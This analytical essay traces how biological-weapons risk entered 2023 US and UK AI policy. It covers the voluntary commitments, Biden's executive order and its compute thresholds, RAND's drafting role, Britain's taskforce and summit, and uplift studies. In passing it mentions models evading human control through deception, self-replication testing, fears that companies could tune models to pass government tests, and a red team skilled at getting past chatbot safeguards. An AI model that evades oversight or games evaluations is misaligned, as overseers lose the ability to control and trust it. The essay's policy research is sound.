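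So officials and companies wrote the commitments together. Officials asked for them, set the deadline and put the text together. The companies supplied ideas and could refuse anything they disliked, because the pledges were voluntary. This makes the commitments weaker evidence of who led, because a text that every company had to accept would have leaned towards what they already did, regardless of who first raised biology.

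It isn't clear who raised biology during those eleven weeks. Officials did not need the companies to tell them about the danger, because Casagrande had briefed them in April. That month Matheny also told lawmakers that using large models to develop "very capable biological weapons" posed grave risks, as reported in FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). But officials left biology out of their account of the May meeting, and it was in the commitments by July, after they had asked the companies for ideas.

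Five days after the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had been pleased to "advocate for and join in" the commitments, and it singled out testing for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. It did not say whom it had lobbied or when, and it was writing when it could claim credit for them. Still, together with the timing, the statement is decent evidence that at least one company pushed for the biological part.

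### What the companies promised on biology

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' eight commitments. In the first, the companies promised to red-team new models, using both their own staff and independent experts, and to pay significant attention to five subjects. The list begins with "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as the ways AI systems can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The other four are cyberattacks, tool use and control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias.

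All five had come up in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 four months earlier. The most telling item is models that copy themselves, because officials worried about cloned voices would probably not have thought of that danger unprompted, whereas OpenAI had already published an experiment on it. Whoever drafted the list had probably read the card or talked to people who did this kind of testing. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, observed that many AI companies already practised red teaming and that the pledge was consistent with what Biden had urged on the executives in May. The pledge may therefore combine the government's general wish for safe products with the companies' particular way of testing them.

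The companies also promised to publish reports on major new models, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them. OpenAI had already published such a report. The companies also agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. Anthropic was briefing governments and other companies at about that time.

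The omissions from the commitments also suggest that the companies wrote them. The commitments apply only to general models more powerful than those then on the market, which included GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The companies therefore promised nothing about products they were already selling. The text would not normally cover a specialised model for designing proteins, and it doesn't mention gene synthesis screening. Biosecurity specialists cared a great deal about both, but the companies that signed were mostly chatbot companies and were not responsible for screening DNA orders.

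In September, eight more companies signed up (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Others had presumably written the biological passage before these companies joined.

### How the executive order defined a dangerous model

Reed also led the work on the executive order. He chaired a meeting of senior officials on AI that was scheduled three times a week. Sullivan and Arati Prabhakar, the head of the White House science office, attended regularly. That summer, Biden asked his cabinet to study, among other things, how to classify the power of new models. So officials were still working out which models the government should watch, although people outside the government had already published an answer.

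The order, as published in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data without human labels. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control.

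A model meets the executive order's definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people using the dangerous ability. This follows from OpenAI's earlier concession about GPT-4 that training a model to refuse requests does not remove the underlying ability.

Much of this can be traced to a paper from early July. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for "highly capable foundation models" that could endanger public safety, and gave four examples of what such models might do.

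| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Let a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons | Make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons |
| Spread highly persuasive, personally tailored disinformation | Not in the definition |
| Give users unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities | Enable powerful offensive cyber operations |
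| Evade human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

Two groups could independently have listed weapons and cyberattacks, but they are much less likely to have independently chosen the phrase "through means of deception" followed by "obfuscation". Someone who worked on the order had very probably read this paper, or a draft or memo that shared its wording. The first half of the definition is older, and its phrases about broad data and self-supervision closely follow a 2021 report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which Anderljung and colleagues quoted.

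Officials adapted the list, adding nuclear and radiological weapons and removing disinformation. The removal is a little surprising given how much Reed and Biden worried about deception, but officials dealt with disinformation in a separate part of the order on labelling AI-generated content.

Company staff and outside advisers wrote the paper together. Its corresponding authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Brookings Institution, both research organisations, but its 24 authors also included several people from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft. Jack Clark of Anthropic commented on the ideas, as did Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The authors warned that putting their names to the paper did not commit their employers to its claims. The government later adopted a definition very like the paper's, and it's hard to say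 whether to credit the company staff or the advisers.

### The computing thresholds

If a definition depends on what a model can do, nobody knows whether a model meets it until developers have built and tested the model. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested using the amount of computing that goes into training as a stand-in, because a developer knows it in advance and it roughly tracks how capable the model will be. Their example was 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. They estimated that this much computing would cost about $100 million or more.

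Biden's order uses the same figure. It told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law about industry and national defence, to require reports from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. Until Commerce worked out a better test, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

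The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order's separate rule for computing clusters starts at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would take eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold but only about 17 minutes to reach the biological one. If Anderljung and colleagues were right about the cost, the 10^23 operations needed to reach the biological threshold would have cost about $100,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

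The lower threshold seems to have a different origin from the rest. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow models from their proposal, including models that optimise a pathogen's virulence, and thought more targeted rules might suit them better. The threshold also fits poorly with the order's definition of the models it covers. A model trained mainly on biological sequences may not count as trained on broad data, may be of little use outside biology, and could have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Somebody seems to have added a rule about biological design tools to a scheme built for chatbots. The AI commission of 2021 and Matheny had worried about AI as a tool for engineering pathogens, so the rule more likely came from officials or advisers than from the chatbot companies. But it isn't public who proposed 10^23 or how they arrived at it.

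Both thresholds share a weakness that Anderljung and colleagues found in any fixed number: as algorithms improve, developers get more capability from the same computing. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, as Amodei told the Senate, a developer could match a model trained this year with 10^26 operations by using half the computing next year, and would not have to report it. Biden partly addressed this by telling the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly.

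Companies above the threshold had to report how they protected their models from theft and how the models did in safety tests. NIST was to write guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model lowered "the barrier to entry" to biological weapons for non-state actors. They also had to report any tests for software vulnerabilities, for the use of tools to influence events, and for self-replication. These topics match the July list, except that the order left out bias and narrowed weapons to biological ones. Before NIST's guidance, a company that had never tested for biology would have had no biology results to report.

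### The studies, the federal data and the synthetic DNA

*What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) notes that nearly all the biological provisions are in section 4, the longest in the order. One part of that section covers AI and CBRN weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons".

Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce such weapons. The department had to consult AI companies, academics and independent testers, and recommend to the president how to regulate or oversee the models that posed a risk. Biden also gave the Defense Department 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study's subjects included models trained on biological data, the use of AI to improve biosecurity, and the danger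 in the government's own pathogen data. The Energy Department was to develop tools to check whether models could produce biological, chemical, nuclear or other threats.

The worry about government data comes up again in a part of the order that doesn't concern companies. Federal agencies publish a great deal of data, and a file that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others. Biden asked for guidelines within 270 days on how to review such data, and gave agencies 180 days after that to review what they held and deal with the worst risks, including the use of the data to train AI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had made a public issue of this, and it is the sort of problem that people who run government databases would think of.

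Biden gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework to "encourage" makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. Government agencies that fund life sciences research then had another 180 days to require the scientists they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Homeland Security was to test how well the screening worked. A supplier could still ignore the framework, but it would lose customers who depended on federal grants.

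The order's screening provision is the clearest case of officials reusing an older government policy. Five agencies already had the job of improving screening under the 2022 biodefence strategy, and Biden told the science office to draw on existing guidance. The order's drafters added a new reason for the work when they wrote that AI could "substantially" increase the risk of misuse. This gave officials another argument for a policy they already wanted.

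### RAND's part in the drafting

The best-known claim about who wrote the order is Politico's report in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role. RAND's head, Matheny, had ties to both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the report in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, which the committee published.

According to the letter, Matheny had openly admitted that RAND helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson then described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and some colleagues had provided "substantial" written drafts and been especially involved in section 4. The scientist is almost certainly Jeff Alstott, who held that title. RAND has also said that Matheny had no role in drafting the order.

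These accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. A recommendation to an official who is writing an order may well be a page of draft text, which RAND could call a recommendation and Politico a draft. Matheny's staff could also have done the work without him. The accounts don't show whether officials or RAND first wanted section 4 to cover biology.

Cruz is not a neutral source. He described section 4 as a plan to control speech, which is a strange reading of rules about computing clusters and synthetic DNA. He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", though most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. But he asked sensible questions. He gave Matheny two weeks to explain RAND's role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it.

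### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz also cited as evidence Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, in which Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations six weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six", but it matches the recommendations less closely than that.

| What Alstott recommended | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
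| Owners of very large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who uses them for big training runs | Owners must report large clusters; Commerce is to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must protect them from theft | Developers must report what protection they have |
| Independent assessors must examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers must report test results; section 4 gives nobody the power to hold a model back |
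| Companies and government get a legal "safe harbor" for sharing safety problems | Nothing of the kind in section 4 |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, must check their customers | A framework encourages customer checks, backed by conditions on federal research money |
| Makers must screen all synthetic DNA above a set length | The same framework, with no set length |

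The executive order covers five of Alstott's six subjects, but mostly in a weaker form. Where Alstott wrote "require", the order usually has "report" or "encourage". Only the reporting of computing clusters stayed about as strong as Alstott proposed.

Alstott's recommendations do match the order, but the match doesn't show that RAND's ideas went into it. RAND staff who wrote drafts for an order signed on 30 October were almost certainly at work by the time Alstott testified on 19 September. He may have been repeating in public what RAND had already proposed in private. He may equally have known what officials were planning and recommended it to senators because he agreed with it, in which case the White House influenced his testimony.

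Alstott and the officials may also have read the same material. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10^26 ten weeks before he did. When the White House science office asked the public for advice on AI, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on national security, recommended thresholds for frontier models, tracking of large data centres and checks on their customers. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information* warned the same office that models might become able to develop new biological weapons. Staff from both organisations had also co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, so their advice was not really independent. But the responses show that several of Alstott's recommendations were widely shared in Washington by the end of July.

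The differences between the testimony and the order are more informative than the similarities. A president can't create a general duty for private companies without a law that authorizes it, so the order relies on three existing powers: demanding information under the Defense Production Act, regulating foreigners' use of American cloud services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and attaching conditions to federal grants. So even if RAND supplied much of the substance, people in government probably decided how far each provision could go. It also isn't clear that the companies weakened the order. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI had suggested to the Commerce Department that registration and licensing might be necessary for risky future models. Clark of Anthropic, however, had opposed licensing.

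Officials also seem to have been less sure of the danger than RAND was. Alstott told senators that existing models could already help non-state actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics, whereas Anthropic had found that current models probably gave little help beyond what the internet offered. Biden's order describes only what AI might do and commissions two studies of the question.

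Dated drafts would settle most of this. If a RAND draft from the summer contained the biological studies or the figure of 10^23, and no earlier White House draft did, the case that these provisions came from outside advisers would be much stronger.

### Where each biological provision came from

The sorting below relies on what people did or published before each text came out, so it is least reliable for the provisions that seem to come from the government. "None known" means that no earlier public proposal has come to light, but a provision based on a private RAND draft would get the same label. The provisions that seem to come from the government are full of deadlines and the titles of obscure officials, which suggests that a civil servant wrote them, but Alstott had been one and would have known how to write that way.

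Despite that doubt, the commitments and the order have different origins. Companies had already done the main thing they promised in July. Almost all the biological measures that the order added were things no company had been doing, and the order most resembles proposals from advisers, company staff writing with advisers, and the government's own biodefence plans.

| Provision | Had companies done it? | Had advisers proposed it? | What government added |
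|---|---|---|---|
| Test new models for biological risk (July) | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, Sandbrink and Anderljung and colleagues | One pledge for seven companies, later fifteen |
| Report biological test results to the government (order) | Partly; Anthropic briefed officials by choice | Yes, Anderljung and colleagues proposed reporting rules | A legal duty |
| Define risky models partly by the help they give non-experts with weapons (order) | No | Yes, Anderljung and colleagues, with company staff among them | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
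| Reporting threshold of 10^26 operations (order) | No | Yes, Anderljung and colleagues, then Alstott | Legal force |
| Threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences (order) | No | None known | Apparently the whole provision |
| Homeland Security and National Academies studies (order) | No; Anthropic had studied only its own models | None known | Apparently both studies |
| Energy Department tools for testing models (order) | Partly; Anthropic was developing automated tests | None known | Government experts and facilities |
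| Security review of federal data (order) | No | None known | Apparently the whole provision |
| Gene synthesis screening (order) | No | Yes, Sandbrink and Alstott | A plan dating from 2022, now tied to AI and to research funding |

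## Whether Britain's taskforce and summit followed the same path

Britain turned to biosecurity in the same months as the United States, so it offers a second test of whether companies or governments led. The British documents mostly show that the government became interested in AI risk because of talk about human extinction and added biology a few months later.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Where the biological concern came from |
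|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The joint statement leaves biology out |
| 12 June | Biological Security Strategy | Existing security work and academic papers |
| 7 September | First report of the Frontier AI Taskforce | No source named |
| September | Scope of the AI Safety Summit | No source named |
| 25 October | Government paper on the risks of frontier AI | Outside experts commented; a companion report drew on intelligence |
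| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | No source named |

### Sunak's meeting with the company heads

The government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April, according to Computer Weekly (2023), so Sunak had committed the money before he met the three company heads. But safety was only part of the taskforce's purpose. A minister later told the UK Parliament that it was meant to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI".

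The UK government's official account of the May meeting, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". National security could include biological weapons, and Anthropic's biology study was well under way by then, so Amodei may have raised the subject, though nobody has said that he did.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting, from two people with knowledge of it. They said Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration became public on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so either Sunak had seen it early or the two people confused separate conversations. It came from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and company heads signed it, so it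 is hard to attribute to companies or advisers alone. It mentioned pandemics only as a comparison for how bad AI might be.

The New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also briefed Sunak at some point in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. So company leaders helped shape Sunak's views on AI, but the subject on record is extinction rather than biosecurity.

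### AI in the Biological Security Strategy

The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) came out less than three weeks after the meeting. Dowden's letter to a parliamentary committee, *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), described it as an update of a 2018 strategy, meant above all to take in the lessons of Covid-19. The strategy took its estimate of the terrorist threat from a 2021 review of defence and foreign policy, which had judged that a successful CBRN attack was likely by 2030.

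The UK Biological Security Strategy treats AI mainly as good news. It includes a long case study of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It covers the danger in one sentence, about AI and robotics automating biology and creating new "cyberbiosecurity risk", citing academic papers from 2018 and 2019. Just before that, it says that more people now have the skills to do high-risk research cheaply, citing a 2018 paper by Kevin Esvelt, who helped prepare the White House demonstration. The chapters on the risks and on prevention do not mention chatbots, although GPT-4 had been on the market for three months when the strategy was published.

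The British document looks much like the American biodefence strategy of 2022, including its remedy. British officials wanted to explore incentives for screening DNA orders and customers, as well as rules for benchtop machines that make DNA. Britain's omission of chatbots is more significant, though, because the American strategy came out before ChatGPT. The omission may be due entirely to the months it takes to clear a long document. But if the people responsible for biological security had been the ones pressing the government about chatbots, they could have added a paragraph on the subject.

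The AlphaFold case study also slightly supports the view that companies led. Before DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and protein database in 2021, it consulted more than 30 experts in fields including biosecurity. That was a year before OpenAI recruited testers for GPT-4. AlphaFold can't explain anything to a beginner, so DeepMind was considering a different danger from the one that alarmed Anthropic.

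On the day the strategy appeared, Sunak told a London technology conference that the leading labs had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The government launched a biological plan and an AI testing plan within hours of each other, apparently without connecting them. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, put the budget for the biological work at £1.5 billion a year, fifteen times the taskforce's entire starting fund.

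### The taskforce and its advisers

Ian Hogarth, an AI investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. Earlier that year he had written an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". When he arrived, the department that housed the taskforce employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI.

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), Hogarth wrote that a system better at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". He cited no test or paper as evidence. None of his seven advisers was a biosecurity specialist. They included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a family doctor, and three national security officials, one of whom was the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

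The biological expertise came from American partner organisations. The September report names Jeff Alstott and his team at RAND. Gryphon Scientific had joined by 30 October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce published its *Second progress report* (2023). So Britain was getting advice from the firm that had tested Claude for Anthropic and from the think tank that had helped the White House with the executive order. It had also hired Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI.

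These overlaps make Britain a poorer test than it first seems, because both governments were hearing from some of the same people.

### The summit's scope and the declaration

In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials limited the meeting to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control over advanced systems. Their first example of misuse was a "bad actor" getting help with biological or cyber-attacks. They did not explain why biology came first. They acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI built on ones already used by civil society groups and companies, probably including the one in the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had objected to the term "frontier AI" that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling it an "undefinable moving-target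 term" that let existing models escape regulation.

The summit's scope allowed for some narrow systems, so biological design tools could have come up. But the main background paper, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), set AlphaFold aside because it can't do as wide a variety of tasks as a chatbot. The law firm Allen & Overy's *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* highlighted the government's concern that ChatGPT could produce detailed instructions for biological or chemical weapons. So the official British concern had moved from automated laboratories to chatbots in four months.

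Eight outside experts commented on the paper, including Bengio and Christiano but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe. A companion report drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. For a third paper, on the longer term, the Government Office for Science (2023) consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. That work began before Sunak met the company heads, which is modest evidence that the meeting did not prompt civil servants to look into AI risk.

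At the summit, a Canadian minister chaired a round table where ministers, companies and researchers discussed misuse. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records the view that models like GPT-4 made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. This is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported about their own models, so the view may well have been based on their tests.

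According to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), Sunak had been pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and the declaration does refer to serious, even catastrophic, harm. It is vaguer about biology than the American texts. The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but the declaration doesn't describe how AI would make biotechnology more dangerous. Vague wording makes it easier for both China and the United States to sign. Biology was also easy to agree on because nearly all the countries present had long since renounced biological weapons by treaty.

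### The charge that advisers redirected British policy

*Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the journalism nonprofit The Citizens, appeared in Byline Times two days before the summit. It argued that people with ties to AI companies and to effective altruism were steering the taskforce towards hypothetical dangers and away from harm that AI was already doing.

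The investigation found many ties to AI companies and effective altruist funders. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had co-founded an investment company backed by Hassabis, among others. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping plan the taskforce's work, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders. Bengio's institute in Montreal had taken about $10 million from Google since 2016.

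The department responsible did not answer The Citizens' questions. The taskforce had already promised that all appointments would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest. Officials wrote in the summit's scope that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing national and international bodies could handle them better. This explains why the summit left those subjects out, but not who had advised Sunak to hold a summit on other risks.

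Clifford had more influence than most advisers. By his own account, he led the taskforce's design and then the preparations and negotiations for the summit. The charge therefore explains fairly well why Britain concentrated on frontier AI, but it explains the attention to biology much less well. Christiano, Bengio and Krueger were known mainly for their concern about losing control of AI, the summit's other category of risk. The three security officials on the board had more obvious reasons to raise biological weapons, and The Citizens did not discuss those officials.

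Later events have made the suspicion harder to dismiss. In 2025 Sunak applied to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to a document from ACOBA, the committee that vets such jobs (*Business appointment application*, 2025). Clifford's job at Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026, while he was chairing ARIA, a government research funding agency. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament that officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards with him. Clifford still resigned as chair within days of the news. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that MPs wanted to know how officials had cleared the conflict of interest. But a job taken in 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence about advice given in 2023, when Anthropic was one of three companies involved and Clifford's known ties were to DeepMind's founders.

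### A government that could test models itself

Britain's main addition was a state body with its own testers. Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to evaluate models so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", whereas President Biden's order relied largely on companies reporting their own results. TIME described Britain as the first country to get the leading labs to agree to tests before release. The American institute did not sign agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024. The British institute, which replaced the taskforce in November 2023, had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart.

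Nobody had settled what "early or priority access" meant when Sunak announced it. Officials asked the labs for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the labs refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They also feared that a company could watch the government's tests and adjust its model to pass them. Under the compromise, the companies kept no logs of the tests, and the testers entered no classified information.

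The second condition is awkward for biology because the most revealing questions may be secret. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives expert help with that virus can do the same with a dangerous one. This method measures how much a model can help but not whether it would refuse the dangerous question, so the institute tests safeguards separately.

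By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. It often kept the results private, could not certify that a model was safe, and had no legal power to make a company act. Sunak came to see the voluntary arrangement as a reason not to legislate. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) quotes him praising how well the companies worked with the London testers. The companies have kept cooperating. In 2026 the institute was the only body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, and it published its evaluation within a week.

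State testing came too late to have caused the turn to biosecurity. The taskforce had only short demonstrations to show at the summit, whose scope already included biology. Testing let Britain check the companies' warnings after it had accepted them.

### How closely the two countries match

Events in Britain followed a different order. In the United States, the companies' first pledges, in July, covered biology. Britain's joint statement with three of the same companies, two months earlier, had left it out. Biology appeared in the taskforce's first report, nearly seven weeks after the American pledges. British officials could have copied the focus on biology from Washington, but they could equally have got it from Anthropic, which wrote in July that it was briefing "governments", or from RAND or their own intelligence agencies.

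Neither country's leader seems to have started with biology. Biden worried about faked voices and images, and Sunak about extinction, yet both countries' official texts put biological misuse at or near the front of their lists of risks. If companies had campaigned to persuade the two leaders, biology would more likely have appeared among the fears they described. It seems more probable that biology became a priority because several groups below them could agree on it. Security officials already knew the threat, AI companies could test for it, and researchers who feared extinction saw an engineered pandemic as one of the few ways it might happen.

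## Whether the evidence of 2023 could have convinced each side separately

Company leaders and officials could have come to share a fear that chatbots help people make biological weapons because each saw good evidence for it, or because one side persuaded the other. If strong public evidence existed in 2023, each side could have read it and become worried separately. If the public evidence was weak, influence is a more likely explanation, whether through private briefings, unpublished test results or advisers whom both sides trusted.

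Weak evidence can be enough to persuade someone who is already half convinced. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot is twice as likely to give impressive-looking answers if it would help an attacker than if it wouldn't. After seeing such answers, an official who had put the chance that it would help at 50% would raise it to 67%, while a sceptic who started at 5% would end up just below 10%. Biodefence officials already feared biological weapons, so they may have needed much less persuading than other people.

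### Accurate answers and uplift

By the summer of 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly shown that their models could answer dangerous questions accurately. But measuring uplift requires comparing how often people succeed with and without a model. If 6 people in 100 succeed using the internet alone and 9 in 100 succeed using both the internet and a model, the uplift is three percentage points, or 1.5-fold. If a search engine would have led the same people to the same answers, the uplift is zero, even if the model's answers are accurate.

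In December 2023, Casagrande acknowledged to senators that his tests of Claude could not show whether its knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether an attacker would do as well with a search engine "or even a library". Alexander Titus, who had been the Defense Department's first principal director for biotechnology, submitted a statement to the same forum (Titus (2023), *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*). He wrote that he had asked numerous teams testing the models how much of the dangerous knowledge was already on the internet, and that to his knowledge nobody had made the comparison. RAND and Gryphon had already run one, which Casagrande described in his own statement that day. If someone as well placed as Titus had not heard of it, most officials probably hadn't either.

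At least one careful reader found the published evidence weak. For *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an anonymous blogger checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models, which anyone can download. The blogger thought the best evidence was Anthropic's statements about its own study, but outsiders could not see the data. The other citations all led back to a single experiment without a control group. Semafor noted that several AI researchers had shared the post.

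### The RAND and Gryphon planning exercise

RAND and Gryphon ran the first known controlled comparison. As Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) explained in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Each of the four scenarios had three main teams. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, a different one for each. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

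Eight experts, two of them from Gryphon, scored every plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and again for its operations, the practical side of carrying out an attack. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, because an attack with good logistics and hopeless biology would still fail. A plan with two scores of 3 therefore gets a 3, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets only 2.2.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

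Casagrande had given senators a more worrying summary seven weeks earlier. He said teams with a model planned the operational side "significantly better", though not the science. RAND's final scores lean only slightly that way.

| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | Internet and a chatbot | Chance of a gap this large if chatbots made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.38 | 37% |
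| Operations | 3.06 | 3.38 | 41% |
| Combined | 3.52 | 3.30 | 64% |

Even the better of the two chatbots gave an operational advantage that was not statistically significant. Casagrande may have been relying on provisional scores, and he warned that the finding was preliminary because there were so few teams. But the senators heard that chatbots had already helped with part of an attack plan, and RAND's published results don't support that claim.

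The exercise was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. The people on a team seem to have mattered more than the chatbot. An extra team skilled at getting past chatbots' safeguards produced the best plan, but mainly by reading scientific papers. One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so RAND was partly measuring that chatbot's safeguards. The result is therefore better evidence about the risk from the products people could use that summer than about the knowledge contained in the models.

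### OpenAI's study of biologists and students

OpenAI published its own study on 31 January 2024, six days after RAND announced its results. The participants were 50 biologists with laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, and the experts who marked the answers did not know who had used GPT-4.

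GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI also found no sign that GPT-4 saved time, although it had reported in the model's system card in March 2023 that testers sometimes saved hours. The tasks were different, and most people in the study finished all five questions in about three hours, so there was less time to save. Still, the time savings were among the system card's most striking claims, and they did not appear when OpenAI added a control group. Participants also found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, which left less for a chatbot to add.

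Whether OpenAI's study found a significant effect depends partly on a statistical choice. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one to look significant by chance, so researchers often apply a correction that sets a stricter threshold for each comparison, as OpenAI did. Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics objected because the results would have been significant without the correction. Their objection is reasonable, since a correction reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss, and in a study of mass-casualty weapons, missing a real effect could be the worse mistake. OpenAI itself warned that with 100 people it could have detected only very large effects.

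Walsh thought neither study was conclusive. They tested planning or finding information, not whether anyone could make a weapon. OpenAI's scoring could also hide partial help, because a person who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. That is a reasonable way to judge an attack, since it would fail at the missing step, but a poor way to find out where a chatbot is useful.

### What each side could have known by itself

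These results came too late to explain the turn to biosecurity. RAND's teams were still questioning chatbots on 22 September 2023, two months after the White House commitments. In preliminary findings, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) reported only that models could produce worrying text and left its practical effect to later research. The final results came out almost three months after the executive order.

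Jeff Alstott of RAND told the Senate on 19 September, three days before the last of those conversations, that existing models could already help with biological attacks. RAND then published a result that pointed the other way. Its publication counts against the idea that RAND was simply producing alarm for its funders, but the timing also means that RAND's advice on the order did not rest on a finished experiment.

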